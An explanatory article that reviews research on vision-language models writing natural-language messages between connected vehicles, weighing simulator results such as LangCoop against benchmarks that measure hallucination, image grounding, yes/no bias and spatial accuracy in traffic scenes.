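# Can vision-language models be trusted to write safety-critical traffic messages?

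## How does a vision-language model come to write messages between vehicles?

Vehicle-to-everything communication, or V2X, is the exchange of short radio messages between vehicles, roadside equipment and other road users. It lets drivers and automated cars learn of things they cannot detect themselves, such as a pedestrian behind a parked van or an accident around the next bend. Connected vehicles and roadside units, which are fixed radios that often have a camera attached, send and receive these messages. Until recently, nearly all such messages were structured, with a set place for each number or code. Since 2025, several research groups have built systems in which cars exchange ordinary English sentences instead, and in some of them a vision-language model writes the sentences from a camera image.

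A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each new token depends on the image, the instructions and the tokens already written. A VLM can describe almost any street scene this way, but a fluent sentence can reflect common patterns in its training text as much as what the image shows. A car that receives a mistaken message may brake, yield or change lanes because of it.

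### What vehicles already send

The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) defines the message formats used in Europe. A vehicle broadcasts its own state in a Cooperative Awareness Message, whose fields include position, heading, speed, acceleration, yaw rate (how fast the vehicle is turning) and steering-wheel angle (ETSI, *SIST EN 302 637-2 V1.4.1*, 2019). American vehicles use a Basic Safety Message for much the same purpose, and neither message requires a camera. *Know What, Know Why* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that vehicles send both types of message every 100 milliseconds.

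A Collective Perception Message passes on what the sender's sensors have detected nearby. ETSI's *Collective Perception Service* (2023) covers vehicles, pedestrians, animals and other objects detected by radars, cameras or lidars (laser scanners). The message describes each object's motion and dimensions, and can give its class with a confidence level, such as an 80 per cent probability that the object is a cyclist. The probabilities for one object must not total more than 100 per cent. The sender also describes its sensors and the regions they cover, so that a receiver can in principle tell an empty stretch of road from one that no sensor covered.

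The hazard warning, officially called a Decentralized Environmental Notification Message (DENM), announces a road hazard or abnormal traffic. Under ETSI's *Specifications of Decentralized Environmental Notification Basic Service* (2019), an application in a car, a roadside unit or a control centre triggers the warning, and the radio network spreads it over a chosen area. The sender can later update or cancel it, and a different station can send a "negation" to declare the event over. The format has fields for the type of event, its position and lane, the direction of traffic it concerns, a linked cause and the quality of the information. An application in the receiving car may show the warning to the driver, who decides what to do, but in an automated car no human makes that decision.

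Structured messages are often wrong too. *Robust Fusion of Object-Level V2X for Learned 3D Object Detection* (Ostendorf, Reiher and colleagues, 2026) cites satellite positions that are off by several metres among tall buildings, and delivery delays of tens to hundreds of milliseconds. A receiver that simply overlays such data on its own sensor data may detect objects that do not exist. But these errors are numerical, and engineers can prepare for them. Ostendorf and colleagues trained a detector on deliberately noisy positions, each with an estimate of its accuracy, which made the detector much more robust to increasing noise. It is less clear how engineers could prepare a receiver for false sentences in a similar way.

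### The argument for sentences

Critics of the structured formats mostly complain that they carry too little meaning. Sun and colleagues write that when a roadside unit detects a pedestrian, every car in range gets the same alert regardless of its lane or direction, so some cars slow down unnecessarily. The way operators use the formats is probably partly to blame, since the European hazard warning already has places for traffic direction and cause, but a code for "pedestrian on the road" still leaves out a lot.

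Gao, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Automated Vehicles Should be Connected with Natural Language* that vehicles should send each other messages in ordinary language. In their example, a car announces that it is slowing down "because there's a cyclist on the right shoulder who appears unsteady". The sentence takes under 100 bytes and gives an observation, a judgement about it, the car's next action and the reason. Raw sensor data would need megabytes to convey the same scene and still wouldn't show what the car meant to do.

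Comparing a sentence only with raw data somewhat overstates its advantage. The same researchers estimate that lists of object boxes also fit within the capacity of all three common V2X radio technologies, even when many cars are transmitting. Images, laser scans and the internal features of neural networks do not fit. Small size is therefore a good reason to prefer text to images, but hardly a reason to prefer it to a Collective Perception Message.

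The need to communicate intent is a better argument for free text, though a structured format can also carry intent. SAE's *Application Protocol and Requirements for Maneuver Sharing and Coordinating Service* (2023), from the American engineering body that standardises V2X messages, defines message sets for sharing and coordinating manoeuvres, so a car can announce a lane change without free text. The advantage of free text is that it can describe things the committee did not foresee, such as an unsteady cyclist.

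Cars of different makes can share neural-network features only if their networks match or have had extra training to align them. Gao and colleagues warn that this sharing can fail silently even between two networks of identical design, if their training data differed slightly. Any car with a VLM could read an English sentence, whatever its sensors, and so could a remote operator or a traffic controller. Gao and colleagues describe a driverless Waymo car that stopped in a construction zone and had no way to tell the people around it why.

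They criticize shared object lists because a missed or false detection can have severe results, with little chance of correction. This criticism applies equally to their own method's messages, such as a sentence about a cyclist. Such a sentence also lacks the confidence level that a Collective Perception Message provides, a gap that a later system, UNCAP, is meant to fill.

### LangCoop, from camera to controls

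*LangCoop* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which shares some authors with the paper that made that argument, gives the most complete worked example of a VLM writing for other cars. It takes a single 800-by-600-pixel image from each car's front camera and gives a VLM four prompts. In response to the first two, the model describes the whole scene and then the objects that matter to the driving task. The third supplies the relative location of the car's next navigation goal, so that the model reasons towards a destination. In response to the fourth, the model states the car's planned action and the reason for it. The model works zero-shot, meaning without any training on the task. A different model can handle each stage, so an operator can reserve an expensive model for the hardest stage.

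Software then puts the answers into a packet of less than 2 kilobytes, along with metadata such as the car's location, velocity and acceleration. The metadata resemble an ordinary Cooperative Awareness Message. The packet describes other road users only in the model's prose. The sample that Gao and colleagues print describes a light-coloured car as "moving forward", whereas a Collective Perception Message would give the motion in numbers.

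The receiving car adjusts the packet for the difference in position and time, adds its own description of the scene, and passes both to a VLM, which produces a driving decision. The researchers tried three forms of decision. A list of waypoints worked badly, with driving scores of 5.0 and 1.3 out of 100 for the two cars. Direct commands for steering, throttle and brake did much better, as did a plan of speed and curvature over time, which became the default. In the researchers' illustration, a leading car approaches a junction and sends its intention to slow down. The car behind, which had meant to carry on, slows as well, as the researchers wanted. However, they describe no step at which the receiver checks the packet's statements before using them, and nothing in the design would have prevented the same response if the leading car's reason for slowing had been imaginary.

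The test took place in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. It had 10 scenarios in one virtual town, each with two connected cars among simulated vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists, and a radio range of 200 metres. Both cars ran GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The main measure was the driving score, the share of the route completed multiplied by a penalty factor:

driving score = route completion × (1 − infraction penalty)

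Collisions, traffic-light violations and lane invasions all add to the infraction penalty, each according to its severity.

| What the cars exchanged | Driving score (car 1 / car 2) | Route completed, % (car 1 / car 2) | Data sent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 13.5 / 11.35 | 33.1 / 29.44 | 0 |
| Camera image | 15.3 / 31.3 | 38.9 / 60.7 | 43.1 KB |
| Text packet | 35.1 / 42.8 | 71.6 / 80.1 | 1.8 KB |
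| Image and text packet | 33.1 / 48.8 | 74.9 / 90.3 | 44.9 KB |

Text alone beat the image for both cars, with about 4 per cent of the data. The gain over no cooperation is large, but it starts from a very low base. A car that scores 42.8 out of 100 still drives badly. The results also cover only ten scenarios and have no error ranges.

It is unclear which part of the packet helped. No version of the test sent the metadata alone, so the other car's position and speed, which today's structured messages already carry, may account for part of the improvement. Another experiment adds to the doubt. Gao and colleagues let a car running GPT-4o-mini exchange images and text with one running a weaker model, Llama 3.2 11B. The GPT-4o-mini car's score rose from 16.7 to 51.9 with the weaker model's messages, while the Llama car's score barely improved, from 11.5 to 12.6. The choice of model clearly affects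 the driving. Among the six models compared, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.1 with the second car and Llama 3.2 scored 19.0. All six date from 2024 or early 2025, and stronger models have since replaced them.

A bigger gap for trusting the messages is that the team measured driving score, route completion, time and data volume, but not whether the descriptions were true. If a packet includes a cyclist who isn't there and the receiving car slows for a moment, that doesn't lower the driving score as long as the car finishes its route, and leaving out a real cyclist lowers it only if a violation follows. I would not read a high driving score as evidence of accurate messages, which it was not designed to provide.

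### The objection that text is slow and loses detail

A VLM has to run its whole network once for every token it writes, so a paragraph takes many runs. *LACO* (Chen, Wu and Lee, 2026) measured the delay in a simulation built on LangCoop's, using existing models that turn camera images into driving commands. Producing and sending a message in language took 1.3 seconds with a model of half a billion parameters, and between 7.8 and 8.5 seconds with models of seven billion. A car at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 18 metres in 1.3 seconds and nearly 120 metres in 8.5, so the sender of a warning about a cyclist would already have left the street it described.

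The model takes a second or more to write the text, but sending text instead of an image saves only about a tenth of a second. At 3 megabits a second, the bottom of the range that Gao and colleagues give for the older short-range V2X radios, LangCoop's 43.1-kilobyte image would take a little over a tenth of a second to transmit on an empty channel, and its text about 5 milliseconds. The text's smaller size matters when dozens of cars share the channel.

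Chen and colleagues also object that a short string of tokens discards much of what the model had worked out from the image. In their alternative, each car sends part of its model's key-value cache, which stores the intermediate results the model builds up as it processes an image and reasons about it. The system takes the entries that received the most attention, only from the first tenth of the network's layers, and feeds them into the other car's model. This took 0.2 to 0.43 seconds. Across five model configurations, messages in language raised the second car's driving score by 1 to 7 points over no communication, and the cache method raised it by about 6 to 14.

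The objection is convincing on speed, at least for models of this size on the graphics cards used. But the cache has other problems as a replacement for text. Each exchange required between 103 and 4,881 kilobytes, compared with about 2 for text. Sending the largest within the reported 0.43 seconds would require a link of some 90 megabits a second, more than three times the best rate of the older radios. People cannot read the cache, and a car with a different model could not use it without some form of translation. False content also remains a problem. When the researchers shared the whole cache, a car whose own lane was clear sometimes braked for a hazard that only the other car faced. They also suspect that too many rounds of silent reasoning build up "hallucinated noise" in what the cars share.

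Other teams have kept the language and tried to limit the delay. In *CoopReflect*, Cui, Tang and colleagues (2026) had simulated cars discuss their failures after each run and apply the lessons in the next. They then trained a much smaller model to imitate the result, which cut the time per decision from about 10 seconds to under half a second. A rule-based program described the scene to the cars from the simulator's records, so their messages never depended on reading an image correctly. *CoLMDriver* (Liu, Liu and colleagues) lets cars negotiate in language for up to three rounds while a separate, faster planner keeps driving. It scored 88.53, against 78.38 for a method that uses traffic rules to decide the order in which cars go.

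Cui and colleagues also found that, before any training, cars that could exchange messages did not reliably do better than silent ones. In a highway-exit scenario, the cars with messaging collided in 53.3 per cent of cases and the silent cars in 33.3 per cent, although the results varied a good deal between runs. Sometimes the receiving model chose the wrong action even though the messages made sense to a human reader.

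### How far this has left the simulator

LangCoop, LACO, CoopReflect and CoLMDriver all ran in the CARLA simulator. Ordinary V2X is much more mature. China's new-car safety programme has assessed it since 2024, and Sun and colleagues report a test in Wuhan with 200 roadside units, in which more than 95 per cent of packets arrived at ranges of up to 50 metres.

The same team demonstrated a system closer to the VLM idea on a public street in Beijing. A roadside camera watched for pedestrians hidden from approaching drivers by parked vehicles. When it found one, the roadside unit broadcast a conventional alert, and a second system encoded the important contents of the image and sent them over a 5G network to a test car. In the car, a decoder rebuilt the pedestrian's figure and laid it over the live view on a dashboard display, as if the parked vehicle were transparent. The demonstration showed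 that the equipment works together outdoors, but no VLM wrote sentences, and the published account gives no count of pedestrians missed or shown in the wrong place. The claimed benefit to traffic flow comes from a separate simulation.

So far, the evidence in favor of VLM-written messages comes from simulation. SafeCoop, which studies how false messages affect the receiving car, also uses simulation. In another experiment, a model filled in the fields of a standard hazard warning. A fixed format limits what the model can write, but a correctly formatted field can still contain a false value.

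### Ways for a message to be false

Researchers use "hallucination" to mean model output that the image does not support. For traffic messages, it helps to sort hallucinations by what the receiving car would get wrong. Suppose the sender's camera shows a cyclist riding ahead along the right shoulder and nobody else on the road.

*Fabrication* means reporting a road user or hazard that is not there. In this scene, "Pedestrian stepping out from the left" would be a fabrication. "Cyclist ahead, braking" would be one if the same road were empty. The receiver brakes unnecessarily, which is a nuisance on a quiet street but dangerous when a lorry is close behind.

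*Omission* is the failure to report a relevant road user or hazard. For example, the message reads "Road ahead clear" when a cyclist is in plain view of the sender. A receiver that can also see the cyclist may come to no harm, but V2X is most useful when the receiver can't, and it may then have only the message to rely on.

*Misdescription* is reporting a real object with the wrong position, motion, type or cause. For example, a message might say "Cyclist stopped on the left shoulder" when the cyclist is riding on the right. A receiver that moved right to leave room would steer towards the cyclist. Words like "left" are also risky because they depend on which way the sender is facing, and the sides are reversed for an oncoming car.

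Occlusion, where one object hides another from the camera, complicates the count. If a van hides a cyclist, a message that omits the cyclist reflects a limit of the sensor, not a hallucination by the model. But the image cannot support the message "Nobody behind the van", whether or not a cyclist is there.

That last example is about *grounding*, the dependence of a statement on evidence in the sensor data rather than on what is usual in such scenes. A model that sees a cycle lane and writes "cyclist in the cycle lane" may be right because cycle lanes often have cyclists in them. If it would have written the same words about an empty lane, the statement is not grounded, even if it happens to be true. A grounding check is any procedure that tests a statement against sensor data or other evidence before a car sends it or acts on it. For example, one could compare the sentence with the output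 of a separate object detector, or ask the model again with the cyclist painted out of the image.

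## Do the models report what is actually in the image?

A model can answer many questions about traffic correctly without basing its answers on the image, because most cars are going straight ahead and drivers at night should have their headlights on. Such answers are almost useless in a hazard warning, since the receiving car can make the same assumptions itself. It needs the message for unusual cases, such as a cyclist riding against traffic.

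Researchers test whether a model's answers depend on the image by asking the same question with the real image, a blank one, and one in which they have changed something relevant. Suppose a model can tell in 60 per cent of cases whether the car ahead is turning. If it is still right 60 per cent of the time with a blank image, the real image has added nothing to its score, and the answers probably come from the wording of the question and from what is usual on roads. The changed image catches failures that the blank one misses, because a model may decline to answer when there is no picture but still overlook details when there is one. For example, a researcher might add fog to a street scene, keep the rest the same, and check whether the answer about headlights changes.

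In nearly all the published tests, models answer prepared questions about recorded images. These answers are easier to mark than the free descriptions that a system like LangCoop sends. A model that invents a pedestrian when asked about pedestrians might not have mentioned one unprompted, and it may also leave out things that nobody asked about.

### GPT-4o and the black image

Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, replaced camera images with black ones and put the same questions to twelve models. Their benchmark, DriveBench, has 20,498 questions about real driving scenes. Some are multiple-choice questions on how a given road user is moving, with three possible answers, so that guessing would be right about 33 per cent of the time. The researchers gave results for the seven models that beat guessing when they had the real image:

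| Model | Correct with real image, % | Correct with black image, % |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 59.0 | 59.5 |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5 | 58.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 59.0 | 56.5 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0 | 34.5 |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 60.0 | 23.5 |
| Phi-3 | 54.5 | 17.5 |
| People | 93.3 | not tested |

The first four models did about as well without the picture as with it. They could guess from the questions, because each one names the camera and the object's position in the frame, and a vehicle in the middle of the front view is usually going ahead. Such guessing works better when one answer is much more common than the others. In the dataset from which Xie and colleagues drew their questions, "going straight" was the right answer to 78.6 per cent of those about the car's own next movement. They rebalanced the options for DriveBench, but GPT-4o still scored no lower when the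 picture was blacked out.

At least one of these models, Qwen2-VL 72B, clearly used its images. Its score fell by 36.5 points, to below the guessing rate, when it was given a black image instead. It may have scored that low because it often declined to choose an answer, which is what a sender of traffic messages should do when its camera fails.

Bad images caused a related problem. Xie and colleagues simulated snow, darkness, lens damage and a dozen other faults. Most models' accuracy hardly changed, although people's accuracy fell a good deal. But when the question mentioned the fault, most models became less accurate, partly because they began to answer that they could not tell. LLaVA-NeXT's accuracy fell by nearly 20 points on average. The models could often identify the fault when asked directly, but they rarely mentioned it unprompted. A car with a dirty lens might therefore send messages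 as confident as those from a car with a clean one, unless another part of the system gave the model information about the dirt.

### Leaning towards yes or no

DriveBench shows that a model can score well without using the image, but accuracy alone doesn't show which kind of false message to expect. *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* (Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar, 2026) addresses this with 26,788 yes/no questions about 520 images. The images cover bad weather and road junctions, and 72 are artificially altered. Most of the questions are about what a driver should do or watch for, such as "Should the driver turn on the headlights?" A program worked out the correct answers from existing labels for the weather, the time of day, the traffic lights and the objects in view. This makes the test easy to repeat, but on questions of judgement, some answers counted as errors may just be disagreements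 with the program's rule.

The six models are all small and open, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, and the researchers used them zero-shot. The best accuracy was 78.3 per cent on the weather questions and 80.2 per cent at junctions. The researchers also calculated an affirmation gap for each model:

affirmation gap = accuracy when the right answer is yes − accuracy when the right answer is no

A model with no bias toward "yes" or "no" has a gap near zero. A large positive gap means the model outputs "yes" too readily, and a large negative gap means it outputs "no" too readily.

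| Model | Weather accuracy, % | When answer is yes, % | When answer is no, % | Gap, weather | Gap, junctions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moondream 2B | 60.1 | 76.0 | 46.5 | +29.5 | +39.5 |
| PaliGemma 3B | 66.7 | 67.8 | 65.8 | +2.0 | +3.4 |
| SmolVLM 2.2B | 66.7 | 43.8 | 85.8 | −42.0 | −3.2 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 8B | 78.3 | 74.5 | 81.5 | −7.0 | +3.4 |
| InternVL3 8B | 75.8 | 85.8 | 67.4 | +18.4 | −2.5 |
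| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 76.2 | 72.8 | 79.0 | −6.2 | −2.5 |

PaliGemma and SmolVLM have the same weather accuracy but would behave quite differently as senders. When asked whether somebody is crossing, a model that leans towards yes will fabricate people on empty crossings. Moondream said yes to more than half of the weather questions whose answer was no. A model that leans towards no will instead omit people who are there. SmolVLM wrongly said no to 56 per cent of the weather questions whose answer was yes, and a car that relied on it would not be warned about many real hazards.

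A model's leaning depends on the kind of question, so a correction measured on weather questions could do harm at a junction. SmolVLM's gap almost vanished at junctions, and InternVL3's changed sign. On a further set of questions about the positions and likely movements of road users, SmolVLM's gap returned to about −42 and Moondream's reached +78.

These benchmarks also contain many more "yes" cases than a camera would meet on the road. If a share *p* of the images contains a hazard, and the model reports a fraction *h* of the real hazards and raises a false alarm on a fraction *f* of the empty scenes, then

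share of warnings that are true = *ph* / (*ph* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

A model that is right nearly four times out of five could still be useless for warnings if hazards are rare. Suppose a camera has a hazard in view in one image out of a hundred. With LLaVA-OneVision's weather figures, which were the best of the six (*h* = 0.745, *f* = 0.185), about 4 per cent of its warnings would be true. With Moondream's figures, between 1 and 2 per cent would be true. This is only an illustration, since the weather questions are not all about hazards and a real system would combine many images before sending a warning.

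Gangisetty and colleagues also asked some of the models to explain their answers. The explanations for wrong answers tended to consist of general safety advice and invented details, such as a wet road or a blocked line of sight. When given a blank image, the models often still gave confident driving advice, and other times refused to answer. In a V2X message, invented details may be a more serious problem than general advice. Telling a car to slow down on a dry road does limited harm, but adding "wet road" gives the car a false fact that it can pass on.

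### Adding fog, and adding "not"

All six models did better on night scenes than on clear-day scenes, although clear-day scenes are easier to see. Gangisetty and colleagues suspect that the models were exploiting how often the right answer at night is yes. Moondream got 80 per cent of the night questions right and 37 per cent of the clear-day ones, where the driver usually did not need to act.

To test this more directly, the team added artificial fog, rain or snow to clear scenes, leaving the street unchanged, and counted how often each model's answers changed. The average was 29 per cent, with a range from 13 per cent for Moondream to 39 per cent for PaliGemma. The team treats these figures as low, but they are hard to interpret because fog should not change the right answer to many questions, such as whether there is a traffic light. PaliGemma changed its answers most often and was not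 among the more accurate models, so some of its changes may well have been mistakes. Moondream's result is more informative, since it gave the same answer in about six cases out of seven despite the added weather.

Negation caused the models more trouble than the weather did. When a weather question was reworded without changing its meaning, the models kept to their answer 79 to 87 per cent of the time. When the question was negated, so that the correct answer flipped, five of the six models scored between 37 and 52 per cent, where guessing would give 50. Only Qwen2.5-VL did clearly better, with 73 per cent. A model that overlooked the "not" would score 100 per cent minus its usual accuracy. For Moondream that would be about 40 per cent, and it scored 37.

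Traffic messages often contain negatives, such as "no pedestrians on the crossing" or "the left lane is not clear". A receiving car that uses a VLM to interpret such a sentence could miss the negative and act on the opposite meaning. One advantage of a hazard warning with a coded field over free text is that it avoids this error, because the field contains no negative.

### When the picture is there but the evidence isn't

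Black images are rare in a working car, and a more common problem is an image that shows a road user but not enough to support the model's statement about it. For example, a single frame can show a car without showing whether it is moving. LangCoop gives its model one frame, but the sample message still describes a car as "moving forward".

*Benchmarking Evidence Sufficiency in Vision–Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Nguyen, Chowdhury and Das, 2026) tests this situation. Each question comes in two versions. In the first, the model gets all the camera views and moments it needs to answer. In the second, the researchers withhold some of them, often with the road user still clearly visible, and the model should abstain. The test set has 2,830 pairs made from real recordings.

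None of the five small open models abstained reliably. Gemma-4-12B, the best of them, answered 30 per cent of the questions after the evidence had gone. LLaVA-OneVision-7B answered 71 per cent, and the other three between 51 and 59. Gemma handled both versions of a question correctly in 44 per cent of pairs, and no other model got above 18. The models did this badly even though abstaining was one of the possible answers, an option that a prompt asking only for a description of the scene doesn't offer.

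Unlike the other weaknesses, this one improved greatly with training. After fine-tuning on pairs of the same kind, Gemma answered without sufficient evidence in 0.4 per cent of cases, down from 30, and Qwen3-VL-8B in 1.7 per cent, down from 51. Both also became more accurate when the evidence was sufficient, so they had not merely learned to withhold answers. The test scenes were new to the models, but they came from the same collection of recordings and were built by the same rules. It is not yet known whether the improvement would hold with a different camera or an open request for a description. Still, the untrained scores seem to reflect a lack of training more than a fixed limit of such models.

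### Does a second view get used?

The argument for V2X relies on images taken from another viewpoint. *COVLM-BENCH* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models use them, with 2,196 pairs of images taken at the same moment by a car and a roadside camera on real streets. Of the objects labelled in these scenes, 44 per cent matched only the roadside camera's labels, so the roadside images could add a lot of information.

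The researchers tested eight models zero-shot on 2,861 questions, varying only the roadside image, which was correct, missing, black, or from a different street. With the correct image, accuracy ranged from 16.9 per cent for Idefics3-8B to 51.1 per cent for Qwen3-VL-32B, by far the largest model in the group. Qwen3-VL-32B fell to about 17 or 18 per cent in each of the other conditions. The smaller models scored at most 11 points higher with the correct image than their better result with a missing or black one, and LLaVA-OneVision-7B scored one point lower with the correct image than with a black one.

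The overall figures mix different kinds of question. Some ask which objects only the roadside camera can see, or how far away the nearest of them is, and nobody could answer these properly without the roadside image. On these questions, Qwen3-VL-32B scored 62.4 per cent with the right image and 1.8 per cent with an image of the wrong street. The seven smaller models scored between 1.3 and 15.6 per cent even with the right image. The prompt listed every object with its position and distance, so the models only had to work out from the two annotated images which camera could see which object. A VLM that writes messages from a raw image does not get this list.

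Other questions ask for the safest manoeuvre, and on these the extra view often lowered the score. Qwen3-VL-32B chose the expected option 39 per cent of the time with the right roadside image and 51 per cent with a black one. But the expected option was whatever the human driver had done, so the lower score doesn't show that the model's choices were less safe. It may have chosen more cautious manoeuvres because the roadside image showed more traffic.

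Yang and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter model to plan the car's path from both images, and its errors suggest that it gained little from having the right roadside image. Its predicted position three seconds ahead was off by 4.91 metres on average with the right roadside image and by 4.98 metres with a picture of another street. The right image gave the better prediction in only 51 per cent of cases. The model was still reacting to the roadside image, since the wrong picture shifted its planned path by 0.73 metres on average.

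Qwen3-VL-32B, the top scorer, also drafted the benchmark's annotations. This is a limited concern for the scores, because fixed rules computed the answers to all the scored questions from recorded positions and movements. The drafts also provide some of the closest available evidence on how often a VLM's traffic descriptions are false. The model had both the images and the object records when it wrote them. Two reviewers checked a sample of 100 question records and written explanations, and about 10 per cent failed because they contradicted the images or the object records. That result is compatible with a true rate of about 5 to 17 per cent, and the model's own error rate may be higher because some of the sampled answers came from the rules. The team corrected the faulty items before release, but a car sending a live warning would have no reviewer to catch such errors.

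*V2X-QA* (You, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared ten commercial and open models on multiple-choice questions about car-only, roadside-only and combined views. It too found that combining views remained difficult, because the model itself has to match the same objects across two directions. But models could make meaningful use of a roadside view alone to judge the general state of the traffic, which is mildly encouraging for a roadside unit that describes only its own camera's view.

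### How far this holds for stronger models

Most of these results concern models that are small, old or both. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and none of the models in the yes/no tests has more than 8 billion parameters. Small models are still relevant to V2X because of the delays found in the LACO experiments. A car that must warn others in time can't easily run a larger model, though a roadside unit with a fast link to a data centre might be able to use one.

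There appears to be no published blank-image or altered-scene test of the leading late-2026 models on traffic images. *Can MLLMs Reason over Surround-View Driving Videos?* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest substitute. It tests models on video, using 4,303 questions about real clips from six cameras around a car. GPT-5.5 scored 80.1 out of 100, Gemini 3 Pro 78.3 and Claude Opus 4.6 75.9, while people scored 88.5. All three models have since had successors. The commercial models now trail people by a modest margin overall and are weakest on motion.

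The same test suggests that models trained specially for driving or robotics guess more. Three of them scored between 95 and 99 on questions about what the car should do next, about as well as people or slightly better. On questions about what was moving and how, specialist models averaged 28 to 34. A model that picks the right manoeuvre without correctly identifying what the other vehicles are doing is presumably relying on what drivers usually do. On this evidence, a specialist model could be a poor choice for writing traffic messages, even though car makers might be inclined to use one.

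*An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), a set of 85 visual puzzles unrelated to driving, includes a test of a 2026 model, GPT-5.5, without images. The model scored 2.4 per cent without the image and 10.6 per cent with it at the highest reasoning setting, while people scored 96.1 per cent. The puzzles were so hard for the model that the comparison shows little about guessing. In *DrivingBench*, Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler (2026) had four models steer a real Toyota Corolla slowly around cones in a car park. Only GPT-6 Astra finished the course, on its second attempt, and Claude Fable 5.1 and the other two never got past halfway. That result depends on steering skill and thinking time as much as on visual perception.

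*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on what the newest models see. Its 544 questions are easy for people, and more than half involve an image. One is to count the coffee mugs that have no steam rising from them. The five best of 18 models were right 96 to 98 per cent of the time on a single try. They averaged 86 per cent on a stricter test, which grouped the questions into sets of four close variants and required a model to answer all four correctly, four times each.

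The questions are deliberately hard, since the team kept only those that some earlier model had failed. People, unlike the models, were not asked to be right sixteen times in a row. Individuals answered 91 per cent of the original questions correctly, which is below the best models' score on a single try. The exam therefore doesn't show that the leading models see worse than people in general, but it does show where they still make errors. Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers. The largest causes were misjudging a position, direction or path (31 per cent of all wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23 per cent). In 16 per cent of the failed cases, the error involved a partly hidden or overlapped object. A model must also judge position, number and partial occlusion correctly to write a warning about a cyclist beside a row of parked cars.

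The choice of model matters even among the best models. On the purely visual questions, GPT-6.2 Astra met the sixteen-answer standard 90 per cent of the time and Claude Fable 5.2 only 62 per cent. Letting a model think for longer helped greatly with arithmetic and symbols but did little on visual questions. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high added 42 points on mathematical questions and 3 points on visual ones. A quick answer about an image may therefore be nearly as reliable as a slow one, which is useful for a sender in a hurry.

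GPT-6.2 Astra also tended to fail on the same questions. With 97.8 per cent accuracy and random errors, it would have answered only about 70 per cent of questions correctly sixteen times in a row. It did so for 92 per cent, because it got a few questions wrong nearly every time and the rest right. Asking it the same question again would therefore expose almost none of those mistakes. The wording of an answer often doesn't reveal a mistake either. According to Kelly and colleagues, Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered an alternative in 39 per cent of failed cases, Google's in 14 per cent and OpenAI's in 7 per cent.

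## Can they say where a cyclist is and whether a vehicle is braking?

When a car receives a message about a cyclist, whether it should brake, steer or carry on depends on which side the cyclist is on, how far away they are, and how fast and in which direction they are moving. If there is another vehicle in front, it also depends on whether that vehicle is slowing down. Even the strongest models still get such details wrong. Misjudged positions, directions and paths caused nearly a third of the wrong answers in the exam that Kelly and colleagues gave to late-2026 models. The evidence on traffic scenes is older and more limited. It comes mostly from asking models questions about recorded images, and most of those models date from 2024 or 2025.

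### What a single image leaves out

An image does not record distance. A cyclist 1.7 metres tall and 20 metres away fills the same height in the picture as a 1.3-metre child about 15 metres away, so the model has to infer the distance from clues. One clue is the point where the wheels touch the road, which is lower in the picture for nearer objects. On a flat road,

pixels below the horizon = focal length in pixels × camera height / distance

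A car camera with a 60-degree horizontal view and an image 800 pixels wide has a focal length of about 693 pixels. If it is mounted 1.5 metres above the road, the wheels of a cyclist 20 metres away appear 52 pixels below the horizon, and at 30 metres they appear 35 pixels below it. Between 50 and 60 metres, the difference is less than 4 pixels. If the nose of the car dips by one degree under braking, everything in the image moves by about 12 pixels.

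Direction is easier, because each column of the image corresponds to a fixed angle from the car's heading. But the model needs the lens's field of view to work out that angle, and a prompt that contains only the picture doesn't include it.

To estimate speed, a model needs at least two images and an accurate distance in each. If it places a cyclist one metre too far away in one frame and one metre too near in the next, half a second later, its speed estimate will be wrong by 4 metres a second, about as fast as many cyclists ride. The model also has to allow for the movement of its own car, because a parked van and a braking van both look larger as the car approaches.

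Brake lights can show in a single frame that a vehicle is braking, but they are small. A lamp 15 centimetres across and 40 metres ahead covers between 2 and 3 pixels of the image described above. At night, the tail lamps are also red whether or not the vehicle is braking. Few bicycles have a brake light. Connected vehicles include their deceleration in their routine messages, so a VLM's judgement matters most for cyclists and for vehicles without a transmitter.

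Even a model that has worked out the distance still has to write it down, and *SpaceDrive* (2025) points out that VLMs write coordinates as text, digit by digit. Ordinary training on text penalizes writing "29" instead of "20" about as much as writing "21". The paper's system instead gives the model a separate numerical code for each 3D position, which made its planned paths more accurate.

### Side, distance and speed

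*STRIDE-QA* (Ishihara, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) measured these abilities separately on 409 traffic scenes from Tokyo. Each model received four front-camera frames covering a second and a half. One road user was already marked in every frame, so the model didn't have to find them. It had to state the road user's distance, speed and bearing, which is the angle from straight ahead of the car. The researchers accepted a distance within 25 per cent of the true one, a bearing within 10 degrees and, except at very low speeds, a speed within 20 per cent.

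| Model | Distance right, % | Bearing right, % | Both right, % | Road user's speed right, % |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 34.7 | 41.3 | 18.1 | 13.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 17.4 | 35.7 | 4.6 | 20.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 21.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 10.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B after training | 96.3 | 100 | 96.3 | 59.4 |

The best untrained model placed the road user correctly in fewer than one scene in five. Ishihara and colleagues plotted one untrained model's answers and found that it repeated similar wrong positions whatever the images showed. The prompt instructed the models to make their best estimate if they could not get an exact value, so they had no option to abstain.

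The last row shows that one camera can be enough to place an object in view. But the training and test images came from the same set of cameras, so the model may have learned how position in the picture corresponds to bearing and distance for those cameras only. On a few dozen questions about pictures from other datasets, the trained model judged the distance between two objects correctly 21 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for the original model. Ishihara and colleagues suspect that the answer key for those pictures is less accurate than their own, so these results may exaggerate the problem.

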